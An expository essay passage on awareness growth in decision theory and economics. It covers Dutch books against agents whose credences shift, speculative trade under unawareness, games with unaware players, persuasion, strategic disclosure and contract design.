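The same trick works with awareness growth, although the agent no longer has a plan for the bookmaker to read. Suppose she gives X and Y a credence of 0.5 each. She sells the bookmaker a bet for 0.50 that pays him 1 if X is true. They agree to cancel the bet if neither X nor Y is true, which doesn't affect her price because she is certain that one of them is true. He then mentions Z, and her credences become 0.56 in X, 0.24 in Y and 0.20 in Z. Her credence in X given that X or Y is true is now 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70, so she buys the bet back for 0.70.

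| What is true | Bookmaker's result from buying | Bookmaker's result from selling back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.50 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Y | −0.50 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He gains 0.20 if X or Y is true and nothing otherwise. If he wants a profit in the third case too, he can now pay her 0.04 for a bet that pays 0.20 if Z is true, which is a fair price by her new credences. He then makes 0.16 in all three cases. (If the truth is something neither of them has thought of, he loses the 0.04.)

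The bookmaker needs to foresee which way her price will move. If it fell to 0.30, he would lose 0.20 selling back the bet he bought for 0.50. He also needs to be able to cause the shift. If he had to wait for her to think of Z on her own, he would be holding an ordinary bet, and he would lose his 0.50 if Y turned out to be true. And she has to take each offer at face value. A more suspicious agent might wonder why he wanted a cancellation clause, or why he mentioned Z just after buying a bet that becomes more expensive once she is aware of Z.

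The scheme fails against an agent who follows reverse Bayesianism, because her price stays at 0.50. But this is a weak argument for the rule, since the ratio of her credences in X and Y sometimes ought to change. If 0.70 is the better-informed price, her mistake was to sell at 0.50, which she did before she had heard of Z. Her new credences imply an expected loss of 0.20 on that sale, given that X or Y is true, and buying the bet back only makes that loss certain. If she doesn't buy it back, she loses 0.50 if X is true and gains 0.50 if Y is true.

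### Losing to someone who knows more

A seller can also profit from her unawareness without changing her credences. Before she hears of Z, she'll pay 0.99 for a bet that pays 1 if X or Y is true. A seller who gives Z a credence of 0.20 expects to pay out 0.80, so he expects to gain 0.19. He risks losing 0.01 if X or Y is true, and he may be wrong about how likely Z is.

This is an ordinary loss to a better-informed person. No rule for revising credences could prevent it, because nothing has prompted her to revise them. In the buy-back scheme, by contrast, the bookmaker needs to know only how she will react, and needs no opinion about whether X, Y or Z is true.

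Pettigrew describes a similar weakness, using an argument he credits to Abner Shimony. You think your friend Jan must be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and you give each a credence of 1/3. You therefore buy three bets for £1 each, one on each possibility, and each bet pays £3 if it wins. You break even if one of the three possibilities is true, but lose £3 if Jan is a leftist, which you hadn't considered. Pettigrew thinks noticing this flaw should prompt you to replace your credences, but the flaw alone doesn't determine what the new ones should be.

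### An agent who expects her credences to move

Steele and Stefánsson construct a full Dutch book against an agent who expects to become more aware. They propose a norm, Awareness Reflection, for an agent who predicts that she will gain awareness and that nothing else will happen to her. It requires her current credence in a proposition to equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

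In their example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach has credence 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some weather she hasn't thought of. Suppose she thinks further awareness is equally likely to lower her credence in sun to 0.2 or leave it at 0.4. Her expected future credence in sun is then 0.3, but she keeps her current credence at 0.4. She also doesn't treat the possible drop as evidence about the weather, so even on the supposition that it will happen, her credence in sun is 0.4. To make a Dutch book against her, the bookmaker sells her three bets.

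| She pays | She receives |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 if it is sunny and her credence has dropped |
| 0.20 | 0.40 if her credence hasn't dropped |
| 0.10 | 0.20 if her credence has dropped |

If her credence doesn't drop, she has paid 0.50 and receives 0.40. If it does drop, she receives 0.20 from the last bet. The bookmaker then buys a bet from her, at her new price of 0.20, that pays 1 if it is sunny. This offsets the first bet, so she has again paid 0.50 and received 0.40, and she loses 0.10 in every case.

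The argument requires her to have credences about her own future credences. She must also be certain that her awareness will grow without what Steele and Stefánsson call epistemic interference, such as a mind-altering drug or an experience that transforms her outlook. They acknowledge that one might doubt whether these conditions ever hold, since she can't describe what she might come to think of. They reply that she can predict how awareness growth will affect her credence in sun without knowing what the new possibility will be.

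Even where it applies, this Dutch book does not support reverse Bayesianism. Suppose she thinks her credences are equally likely to become 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud, or 0.2 in sun and 0.6 in cloud. She is certain that their ratio will change from 1:1 to 3:1 in favour of one or the other. But her expected credence in each is still 0.4, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection, and a bookmaker who knows only what she knows can't profit.

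A bookmaker who decides what an agent will hear knows more than she does. If he can tell that a remark about mist will raise her credence in sun to 0.6, he buys a bet on sun from her for 0.40, makes the remark and sells the bet back to her for 0.60. He gains 0.20 whatever the weather. Awareness Reflection protects her from losses she could have predicted, but she couldn't have predicted this one without knowing about the remark.

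Steele and Stefánsson extend the norm to preferences. Suppose an agent prefers going to the beach but predicts that she would prefer to stay at home if she were more aware. She would then be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home. They find this irrational in ordinary cases, because she is paying to act on less information. Their argument seems weaker when an opponent controls what she becomes aware of, since she may have good reason to pay to keep his remarks from affecting her decision.

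### What the arguments for conditionalization support

Pettigrew applies six arguments for conditionalization, including Lewis's, to an agent who becomes aware of something and learns nothing else. Three are pragmatic and concern the choices or bets an agent would make. The other three concern accuracy, which is how close her credences are to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods.

The results depend partly on the kind of awareness growth. In a refinement, the agent splits a possibility she already had, for example by learning that there are two kinds of liberal. In an expansion, she adds a possibility she had left out, such as Jan being a leftist. Pettigrew arrives at three norms. Anything Goes places no constraint on her new credences. The Weak Reflection Principle requires her old credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might adopt under her plan. Conservatism requires her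 to keep all her old credences.

| What the pragmatic and accuracy arguments assess | Refinement | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| The expected value of a plan for updating | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Whether a plan guarantees a loss of money or accuracy | Weak Reflection | Weak Reflection |
| The expected value of the new credences | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

Peter Brown showed that a plan to conditionalize maximizes expected utility in any decision the agent might face, and Greaves and Wallace proved a similar result for accuracy. Calculating a plan's expected value requires knowing what the agent would learn in each possible world. The worlds she can conceive of determine what evidence she would receive, but not what new things she would think of. The expected value is therefore undefined and can't constrain her. One could calculate it for her, using credences that extend her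 own to cover the ways her awareness might grow. That would support Conservatism, but Pettigrew objects that allowing only extensions of her old credences begs the question.

The arguments from guaranteed loss do yield a norm, the Weak Reflection Principle, but he finds it too weak. Suppose you have credence 1/2 that Jan is on the political left and 1/2 that she is on the right. You plan to lower your credence in the left to 5/12 if you learn to distinguish socialists from communists, and your credence in the right to 5/12 if you learn to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. The principle permits this plan because the two responses average out to your old credences, even though there is no apparent reason to respond this way. It constrains actual behaviour even less, because whatever you did on becoming more aware, one can invent a response to some other discovery that would have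 balanced it.

The last pair of arguments uses the agent's old credences to work out which new ones have the highest expected value. The accuracy version comes from Dmitri Gallow. In a refinement, the agent has no new evidence, so keeping her old credences has the highest expected value. If you gave 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative, you must therefore keep liberal at 1/3 when you discover that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew considers this too strict, because you might reasonably have given the three possibilities equal credence only because you had no information about them, and now want to give 1/4 to each of the four. In an expansion, the old credences don't cover all the possibilities, so the agent can't use them to calculate expected value.

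He also argues that even Conservatism binds an agent only while she still sees the world through her old credences. If several sets of credences are rational on the same evidence, hers have authority for her simply because they are hers, and a shock can make her step back from them. Awareness growth often has this effect because she couldn't have considered the new possibility in advance. Typically she realises that she would have set her credences differently if she had known of it from the start. The effect is usually local. Learning that Jan might be a leftist can undermine your credences about Jan's politics, but gives you no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

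A critic can object that if you move from credence p to q without new evidence, holding some credence between them at both times would have guaranteed greater total accuracy. Pettigrew replies that you can no longer choose your earlier credence. Keeping p now may turn out more or less accurate than moving to q. Similarly, the agent who has sold her bet for 0.50 can't undo the sale by refusing to change her mind about X.

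Pettigrew concludes that rationality tightly constrains the response to awareness growth less often than it does the response to evidence. If he's right, an agent can lose to the buy-back scheme without being irrational at any point. The loss depends on a remark whose content she couldn't have considered beforehand, so it seems harsh to call her irrational for failing to prepare for it. Someone who thinks that a rational agent can never be open to a guaranteed loss would have to say that she was irrational at some point.

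### Trade between people who are aware of different things

The agents in these examples never consider why the bookmaker wants to trade, but economists have studied what happens when both sides consider each other's reasons. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014) defines speculative trade as trade that arises purely from differences in information or awareness, which excludes a sale made because the owner needs cash.

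The classic no-trade theorem, due to Milgrom and Stokey, concerns two people who share a prior and conditionalize on different private information. If they have common certainty that both are willing to trade (both are certain of it, both are certain that both are certain, and so on), then neither can strictly prefer to trade. Each treats the other's willingness as evidence about what the other knows, and after taking all of this evidence into account, neither expects to gain. The theorem depends on the shared prior. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) presents theorems stating that either the agents have a common prior or there is a trade they would all agree to.

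Schipper's example again concerns the sale of a firm, currently worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value of a share by $20, and the buyer has thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Each is unaware of the other's possibility but knows that the other is unaware of theirs. If we fill in the probabilities by assuming that the lawsuit and the innovation are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110. At a price of $100, each expects to gain $10 a share. Someone aware of both possibilities would value a share at $100 and expect neither side to gain.

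The two still have a common prior in the relevant sense. Both people's beliefs come from a single probability distribution over the four combinations of lawsuit and innovation, with each person ignoring the event that he or she hasn't thought of. *Unawareness, Beliefs, and Speculative Trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) uses a probabilistic example of this kind to show that a common prior no longer rules out speculative trade. Both sides can strictly prefer to trade while having common certainty that both are willing.

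Even with unawareness, a common prior provably rules out common certainty of a strict preference to trade. The owner hasn't thought of the innovation and knows that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit. As far as he can tell, she values the share at exactly $100 and is indifferent to trading at that price, and she likewise thinks he is indifferent. If each has to pay even a cent to complete the deal, each expects the other to refuse, so any transaction cost, however small, rules out this kind of speculation.

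*Speculative Trade under Unawareness* (Meier and Schipper, 2014) extends the theorem to infinitely many states. Two people with a common prior can't have common certainty that one expects an asset to be worth at most some amount while the other expects it to be worth at least some larger amount. The prior must give positive probability to each set of beliefs a person might have. The proof also assumes there is no endless chain in which one person thinks the other is less aware, thinks the other thinks the same of them, and so on. Meier and Schipper add that Board and Chung proved a similar theorem for unawareness of objects, which holds both when everyone is certain they have overlooked nothing and when everyone is certain they have overlooked something.

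Other models allow speculative trade in more cases. *Speculation under unawareness* finds that unawareness can't generate speculation when there is common knowledge, but can when there isn't, unless people's awareness meets stronger conditions. In *Unawareness of Theorems*, Galanis (2011) models agents whose unawareness also impairs their reasoning about what others know, and finds that the no-trade theorems fail. Fritz and Lederman also construct a model with a common prior in which speculative trade is possible.

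Even where the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues holds, it doesn't prevent a well-informed seller from exploiting a buyer. Suppose the buyer has thought of neither the lawsuit nor the innovation, and the owner offers her a share for $99.50. She expects to gain 50 cents and he expects to gain $9.50. As she sees it, he is selling at a loss, so they don't have common certainty that both prefer to trade. She can still accept, though his offer should puzzle her. Grant and Quiggin, as summarized by Meier and Schipper, think people should infer from past surprises, and from differences in awareness between people, that they may be unaware of something themselves. This may make them cautious enough to decline.

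People with the same credences may also come to disagree after hearing the same news. In *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), certain kinds of public information lead two traders, Alice and Bob, to disagree and then bet. Each starts with 5 units of a good in each of three states. After the information arrives, both prefer a deal that gives Alice 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in each of the others, with Bob taking the rest.

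If Pettigrew is right, awareness growth can have the same effect on two perfectly rational people. Suppose both have credence 1/3 that Jan is a liberal, and a broker tells them that there are two kinds of liberal. One keeps her credence at 1/3, while the other spreads hers evenly over the four possibilities and so moves to 1/2. The broker can buy a bet on "Jan is a liberal" from the first for 0.35 and sell it to the second for 0.49, making 0.14 whatever Jan's politics are.

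## How one player makes another aware, and when it pays

The bookmaker and the broker made money from remarks to people who never questioned their motives. A remark can also benefit the speaker when the listener thinks hard about those motives. The usual description of a game assumes that every player knows every possible move, so game theorists had to change it to work out when this happens.

### A player who has overlooked a move

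*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a small game. Player A moves first and can either go down, which ends the game, or go across, which lets player B choose between down and across.

| Moves | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A goes down | 1 | 1 |
| A goes across, B goes across | 0 | 2 |
| A goes across, B goes down | 2 | 3 |

B prefers 3 to 2, so he would go down. A foresees this and goes across. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

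Now suppose A has never conceived of B's move down. As far as she can tell, going across leads to a payoff of 0, so she goes down and both players get 1. She has reasoned correctly about the game she sees. The equilibrium doesn't predict her choice, because it assumes she is responding to a move she can't conceive of.

B gains by telling A about his move down, because she then goes across, and he gets 3 while she gets 2. Suppose we swap A's payoffs in the last two rows, so that she gets 2 if B goes across and 0 if he goes down. B now gains by staying silent. If A is unaware of his move down, she goes across expecting 2, and he goes down, which gives him 3 and her 0. If he had told her about the move, she would have gone down and he would have got only 1. Halpern and Rêgo's real examples of profitable silence include "sleazy" companies that count on customers not knowing they can complain,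 and armies with technology the enemy hasn't imagined.

### One tree for each awareness state

Game theorists usually draw a game as a single tree, in which each branch is a move. One tree can't show both what B could do and what A thinks B could do. A game with unawareness therefore consists of several trees. The largest contains every move, and each smaller one leaves out the moves that a player in a particular state of awareness hasn't thought of.

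One tree ranks above another if it contains everything in the other and something more. This order may be only partial. If one player has thought of a lawsuit and another of an innovation, neither player's tree contains the other's.

The players' information sets connect the trees. In an ordinary game, an information set is a group of points in the tree that a player can't tell apart when it is her turn. In a game with unawareness, a player can be at a point in the large tree while her information set lies in a smaller one. When A is about to move in the first game, her information set lies in a tree where B can only go across. If B tells her about his other move, her next information set lies in the full tree. A move raises a player's awareness if her information set lies in a larger tree afterwards.

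Halpern and Rêgo express the same idea with a function that maps each point at which a player moves to the game she believes she is playing and the points in that game she considers possible. They assume that players never forget possibilities they have been aware of. In the basic model, they also assume that a player can't believe anyone else is aware of something she isn't aware of herself.

In their main example, both players know every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has overlooked his own move down. Representing this takes three games:

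- the actual game, in which both players are aware of everything;
- the game as A sees it, which starts with a chance event that settles whether B is aware of the move;
- the game as an unaware B would see it, in which the move doesn't exist and A hasn't thought of it either.

Going across gives A an expected payoff of 2(1 − p), so she prefers it to the certain payoff of 1 from going down only if p is below 1/2. If p is above 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which she goes down and both players get 1, although both know about the outcome that would give A 2 and B 3. B could avoid this by mentioning the move, which would prove to A that B is aware of it.

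### A strategy the player can't write down

In ordinary game theory, a strategy specifies what a player would do at each of her information sets. She could, in principle, write it all down before play begins. In a game with unawareness, some of her information sets lie in trees that she can't yet conceive of, so she can't plan for them.

Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate local strategy for each game she might come to believe she is playing. These strategies needn't resemble one another, because discovering a single move may change everything she wants to do.

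*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, by Francetich and Schipper, keeps the full strategy but reinterprets it. In their model, a principal buys goods from an agent who is aware of more possible costs than she is. Her strategy includes her response to hearing about costs she hasn't thought of. She can't have planned that response, so they treat it as something the agent has beliefs about when he decides what to mention. He can think through her reaction to a remark before she can, which gives him an advantage even if she is the better reasoner.

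A player may suspect that there is a move she is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual" move, which stands for an action she can't describe but can assign a value to. For example, a country that suspects its enemy has some unknown weapon might make peace overtures. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to how a chess program searches to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position. A virtual move resembles a catch-all hypothesis and has the same weakness, since the player has to choose the payoffs without knowing what the move is.

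### Why equilibrium is hard to justify

Halpern and Rêgo extend Nash equilibrium to these games. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each local strategy is a best reply to the other local strategies in the game the player believes she is playing. They treat the same person in two awareness states as two separate players, which lets them combine all the trees into one ordinary game and prove that an equilibrium always exists. They justify this separation by arguing that a player who becomes aware of a new move can't change what she did before, and that beforehand she never considered that her view of the game might change.

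This defines an equilibrium without explaining why the players would reach one. In ordinary games, a common explanation is that people have played the game, or similar ones, often enough to settle into a convention. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road because they expect others to do so. Someone who has only just heard of a move has no experience of how people respond to it. Francetich and Schipper avoid equilibrium concepts when awareness changes during play because novel situations typically have no established convention.

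Schipper develops this objection in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021). If players discover a new action while playing, they can't play the same game again, because they now see a different one. So an equilibrium of the original game can't be the settled result of repeated play. Play can settle only once it stops revealing anything new.

The usual replacement is rationalizability. It removes every strategy that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other player, then repeats this with beliefs limited to the strategies that remain, until no more can be removed. This requires players to reason about each other but not to share a convention.

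Generalized equilibrium and rationalizability can disagree even in Halpern and Rêgo's small game. For any value of p, there is a generalized equilibrium in which A goes down because she expects B to go across whatever he is aware of. B's plan doesn't affect his payoff, because his turn never comes, but if it did, an aware B would lose 1 by going across. A version of rationalizability that requires good choices at every information set rules this plan out. However, rationalizability often leaves several outcomes possible where an equilibrium would pick out one.

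### The limit on persuasion by evidence

A speaker who persuades with evidence faces a limit that doesn't apply to one who persuades by raising awareness. The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her credence reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

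If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge never convicts. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts in 30 per cent of cases. But he can do better with an investigation that always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty and reports it with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. The probability of a "guilty" report is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. After such a report, the judge's credence in guilt is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so she convicts. This happens in 60 per cent of cases, even though she knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

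He can't get more than 60 per cent from any investigation. For any evidence E that the judge might or might not receive, her credence in guilt G satisfies

P(G) = P(E) × P(G given E) + P(not E) × P(G given not E).

Her expected credence after the investigation therefore equals her credence before it. If she convicts in a share c of cases, with a credence of at least 0.5 each time, her average credence is at least 0.5c. That average must be 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6.

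By the judge's own prior, no disclosure policy raises or lowers her credence in the defendant's guilt on average. A prosecutor who has already seen a matching fingerprint can predict that showing it will raise her credence. But if she knows that he shows fingerprints only when they match, she will lower it whenever he shows none.

### Moving a credence for certain

Now suppose the charge is theft from a shop's till. The judge has considered only two explanations for the missing money, that the defendant took it or that a colleague did. The defence lawyer says the till's software may have recorded some sales twice, in which case no money is missing. If the judge gives this explanation a credence of δ and follows reverse Bayesianism, she multiplies her credence in guilt by 1 − δ, which lowers it for any positive δ.

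The lawyer can predict this without knowing anything about the till. After the prosecutor's "guilty" report, the judge's credence was exactly 0.5, so she acquits even if δ is tiny. A lawyer who can find a new explanation after every such report reduces the conviction rate from 60 per cent to zero.

If δ is 0.1, the lawyer does much better to wait until the prosecutor has committed himself to an investigation before telling the judge about the software. If she hears of it earlier, her prior for guilt falls to 0.27, and the prosecutor can design a new investigation that convinces her in up to 0.27 / 0.5 = 54 per cent of cases.

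The prosecutor can use awareness growth too. If he names a method of theft that the judge hadn't considered, such as faking refunds, and she gives it credence δ, her credence in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.3(1 − δ) + δ. He gets a conviction without any investigation if δ is at least 2/7 (about 0.29). That is a lot of credence to give a bare suggestion, so the lawyer has the easier task in this example.

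Forbidding the speakers to lie wouldn't help. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give the example of a builder who says that digging near a railway station "may or may not" uncover an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The statement is a tautology, so it carries no information, but it makes a client who hadn't thought of bombs aware of them. The defence lawyer's remark can take the same form and be true however the till works. In practice, most remarks that raise a new possibility also give evidence about it, as when a builder says that a bomb is likely and would delay the work by three days.

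*Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) points out that raising awareness resembles disclosing verifiable information, in that the listener can't ignore it. She can give the new possibility very little credence, but she can't go back to never having thought of it. A catch-all hypothesis would protect the judge better, because if she took all of δ from it, her credence in guilt wouldn't change.

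### Why silence gives bad news away

A speaker may also profit by leaving the listener unaware. When everyone is fully aware, silence tends to fail if the speaker could have proved the facts. In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2017) use an experiment that makes the reason clear.

A seller offers up to four units of a good at $4 each and has no production costs. The good has a quality of 2 or 3 and either feature a or feature b. The seller knows the quality and the feature, and he can be as vague as he likes about them but can't exclude the truth. The buyer's payoffs in dollars, after paying the seller, are as follows.

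| Units bought | Quality 2, feature a | Quality 2, feature b | Quality 3, feature b | Quality 3, feature a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

From left to right, an informed buyer wants one, two, three and four units. The seller always wants to sell as many as possible.

A seller whose good has quality 3 and feature a will prove it and sell four units, so a buyer who gets a vaguer message can conclude that the good isn't of this kind. A seller with quality 3 and feature b then has a reason to prove what he has, since otherwise the buyer may think his good is worse than it is. The same reasoning, which economists call unravelling, then applies to a seller with quality 2 and feature b. Only the seller with quality 2 and feature a has nothing to gain from being precise, so the buyer can identify him by his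 vague message and takes one unit.

The argument works only if the buyer notices what the seller hasn't said. Suppose she has never conceived of the feature and sees the payoffs as they would be with feature b. She infers nothing from a seller's silence about the feature, because she doesn't know there is anything to disclose. The seller with quality 2 and feature a therefore keeps quiet about it. The buyer can still work out that the quality is 2, so she buys two units. The seller earns $8 rather than $4, and the buyer gets $8 when she could have had $14.

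Halpern and Piermont reach the same conclusion for a buyer who is unaware that the good has a rating. They assume that the buyer's beliefs don't change if a seller doesn't reveal the rating. Any seller whose rating suggests below-average quality therefore prefers not to reveal it.

Markets usually contain both aware and unaware buyers. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist whose product may have adverse effects that only some consumers have thought of. The firm is less likely to disclose when a larger share of consumers is unaware. Aware consumers might treat its silence as a bad sign, but disclosure would also alert everyone else.

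Unravelling isn't inevitable even with full awareness. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that disclosure games can also have equilibria in which the sender reveals only some of the information or none of it. People in laboratories also often don't behave as the unravelling argument predicts. Farina and Leccese report in *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025) that in earlier experiments with a single relevant attribute, senders often withheld bad news and receivers were too optimistic about what they hadn't been told. A buyer who isn't suspicious of silence may therefore be fully aware but not very good at this kind of reasoning.

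### The experiment

Li and Schipper's design separates these explanations by comparing two treatments. Participants first played 15 rounds in which the good had a quality but not yet the feature. Each round, the computer formed new pairs within groups of six and assigned the roles of buyer and seller at random, so most people played both. The feature appeared in round 16. In the control treatment, both players learned of it. In the unawareness treatment, the seller learned of it, but the buyer did so only if the seller's message mentioned it. If it did, she received the new payoff table before choosing how much to buy.

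The 2017 draft covers 378 participants at the University of California, Davis, 192 in the control treatment and 186 in the other. The two predictions differ only when the good has quality 2 and feature a, as it did for 58 of the 189 pairs in the last round.

| Treatment | Pairs with quality 2 and feature a | Information unravelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players aware of the feature | 35 | 15 | 43% |
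| Buyer initially unaware | 23 | 5 | 22% |

The difference is in the predicted direction but could well be due to chance (one-sided Fisher exact test, p = 0.0836). That p-value may be slightly too low, because the test treats the pairs as independent, although some came from the same group of six and had been playing with one another for 15 rounds. The theory also predicted unravelling in all 35 control pairs, but it occurred in fewer than half. Li and Schipper suggest that some participants didn't reason far enough about each other, and they call for more data.

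Li and Schipper later collected more data, and their online appendix (2025) contains instructions for one American sample and two Chinese ones. The 2025 version of *Disclosure under Unawareness* again reports a result consistent with the prediction. But on closer examination, Li and Schipper attribute it to buyers who became confused when sellers naively made them aware of the second attribute.

In the theory, the seller stays silent and the buyer reasons correctly about the game she sees. In the experiment, the seller spoke and confused the buyer, so the result is weaker evidence for strategic silence than the comparison between treatments suggests. It does raise the possibility that an opponent could profit from confusion. A person who has just learned of a new consideration and has to decide at once may choose badly for reasons that no rule about credences describes.

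### What to leave out of a contract

The party who drafts a contract chooses which contingencies the other party will read about. Filiz-Ozbay's *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (2012) concerns an insurer who is aware of contingencies that the customer hasn't considered. According to Francetich and Schipper's summary of the result, the insurer has an incentive to mention only some of these contingencies.

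Whether an insurer gains by mentioning floods can depend on how the customer reacts. Suppose a flood would cost a homeowner $1,000 and the insurer puts its probability at 0.02, so that covering it costs him $20 on average. If her credence in a flood would be 0.05 after hearing about it, she would pay up to $50 for cover even if she cared only about expected money, and he would gain up to $30 on average by mentioning floods. If her credence would be 0.01 and she would pay no more than $10, he would do better to insure her only against fire and not mention floods. Reverse Bayesianism allows either reaction, and the insurer only has to guess which is more likely.

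In von Thadden and Zhao's model, also summarized by Francetich and Schipper, an employer (the principal) faces a related choice when she knows of actions that her worker (the agent) hasn't thought of. Telling him may improve his work, but once he can compare more actions, she may have to pay him more to choose the one she wants.

Auctioneers can also gain from leaving bidders unaware. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* finds that when bidders are already aware of all the relevant characteristics of an item, the seller should disclose all the information that costs him nothing to provide. But making bidders aware of a further characteristic changes the expected highest valuation among them and also affects what the seller earns from their unawareness. Pram and Schipper explain that unaware bidders misjudge both their chance of winning and the price they would pay, and the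 seller can profit from this through the entry fee.

### When a contractor mentions costlier contractors

In these examples, the party who designs the contract is the more aware one. Francetich and Schipper reverse this. Their principal is like a homeowner hiring a builder who knows much more than she does about what the work might cost. She doesn't know his cost per unit, so she offers a menu of quantities and payments and lets him choose. Before she offers the menu, he can make her aware of other costs per unit that a builder might have. She then knows that builders with such costs could exist, but not what his own cost is.

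A simplified version with round numbers shows who gains. Suppose q units of work are worth 10q − q²/2 to the principal, and she thinks the agent's cost per unit is 1 or 2, with equal probability. She can't pay each type its cost, because an agent with a cost of 1 would then claim a cost of 2. To prevent this, she has to leave the low-cost type some profit, known as an information rent. The rent grows with the amount she buys from the high-cost type, so she buys less from that type than she otherwise would. Her best menu offers 16 for 9 units and 14 for 7 units. The low-cost type takes the first contract and makes a profit of 7, while the high-cost type takes the second and breaks even.

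The agent now mentions that the cost might be 3. If she gives each of the three costs a credence of 1/3, her best menu offers 21 for 9 units, 19 for 7 units and 15 for 5 units. The first two quantities haven't changed. The 7 units depend on the ratio of her credences in costs 1 and 2, which reverse Bayesianism preserves. But she now pays 5 more for each of these quantities, because she has to stop both lower-cost types from claiming a cost of 3.

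The table gives the agent's profit from her best menu before and after she becomes aware of the missing cost. The last two columns cover the opposite case, in which she is initially aware of costs 2 and 3 but not cost 1.

| Agent's cost per unit | Unaware of cost 3 | Told of cost 3 | Unaware of cost 1 | Told of cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 (no contract) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

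These numbers match Francetich and Schipper's results for three types. If the principal has overlooked the highest cost, every type wants to tell her about it, because the two cheaper types look better by comparison and the most expensive type would otherwise get no acceptable contract. The most expensive type only breaks even in this version, but in theirs rounding leaves him with a small gain. If she has overlooked only low costs, nobody tells her, since knowing about them would make every agent look more expensive.

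Understanding the agent's motives doesn't protect her. She may realise that an agent with a lower cost profits from mentioning a cost of 3, but an agent whose cost really is 3 would mention it too, so the remark doesn't help her tell them apart. If his cost is 1 or 2, the remark costs her 5. If it is 3, she gets work worth 37.5 for 15, when she would otherwise have got nothing. With her new credences of 1/3 each, she expects to gain about 4.2 from having heard the remark, though by her earlier credences it leaves her worse off.

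With more than three types, some of the lower-cost agents may prefer to keep quiet. After hearing about higher costs, the principal may put most of her credence on high-cost agents and stop offering a contract designed for a low-cost one. A low-cost agent would then have to take a contract meant for another type, which may be worse for him than the one he could have had by saying nothing.

### Paying people to raise awareness

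If a player profits from staying silent, a designer can try to change the rules so that the player gains more by speaking. Pram and Schipper do this for procurement and other collective decisions, using procedures in which participants can revise their reports as they become aware of more.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong in an ordinary auction. Two builders bid for a project, and the lower bidder wins but receives the amount of the higher bid. Builders normally do best to bid their true costs, because their bids affect whether they win but not how much they are paid. Ann's cost is 100. Ben's is 90 because he has thought of a new way to lay the foundations. Ann could do the job for 85 with the same method, but she hasn't thought of it. Ben wins and is paid 100, for a profit of 10. If he had mentioned the method beforehand, Ann would have bid 85 and won, and he would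 have earned nothing.

Pram and Schipper's procedure has several rounds. Participants first report their costs in as much detail as they can. A mediator combines everything they have mentioned and reports it back, and the participants may then elaborate on their earlier reports. This continues until nobody wants to add anything. Ann's bid of 100 was honest, but she needs a chance to change it once she has heard of the method, and a single round of bids doesn't give her one.

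To get Ben to speak, the procedure also rewards a participant who is the only one to first raise awareness to the final level. The size of the reward reflects the possible effect on everyone's welfare. Ben needs at least 10 to make up for his lost profit. Ann then does the work at a cost of 85 and receives Ben's bid of 90. The buyer pays at least 100 in total, no less than before, because Ann keeps the 5 saved on the cost of the job.

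Under this arrangement, each participant does best at every stage, as far as they can then anticipate, by reporting truthfully and mentioning everything. Pram and Schipper also show that the organizer needn't run a deficit, so unforeseen contingencies alone don't justify one. Other proposals address narrower problems. Herweg and Schmidt suggest that a neutral arbitrator could deal with flaws in a project's design, but Francetich and Schipper object that this works only if everyone can verify the flaws afterwards, and in practice people often disagree about them. In Piermont's procedure, an expert reveals new aspects of a problem one round at a time, and the decision maker proposes a new contract after each round.

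People may hesitate to join such a scheme because, in the general version of Pram and Schipper's procedure, participants help pay for the rewards that others earn. Someone who joined willingly may regret it when another participant mentions something she had never considered and she has to help pay for the reward. If she already suspects that there are things she hasn't thought of, she may refuse to take part, even without knowing what they are.

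The proof of honesty also assumes that participants can misreport their awareness only by understating it. Ben can conceal a method he has thought of, but he can't report one he hasn't. This assumption is reasonable for builders describing their costs, but it would be much less so for an opponent who could invent a plausible danger and collect a reward for mentioning it.

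## How an updateless agent resists threats

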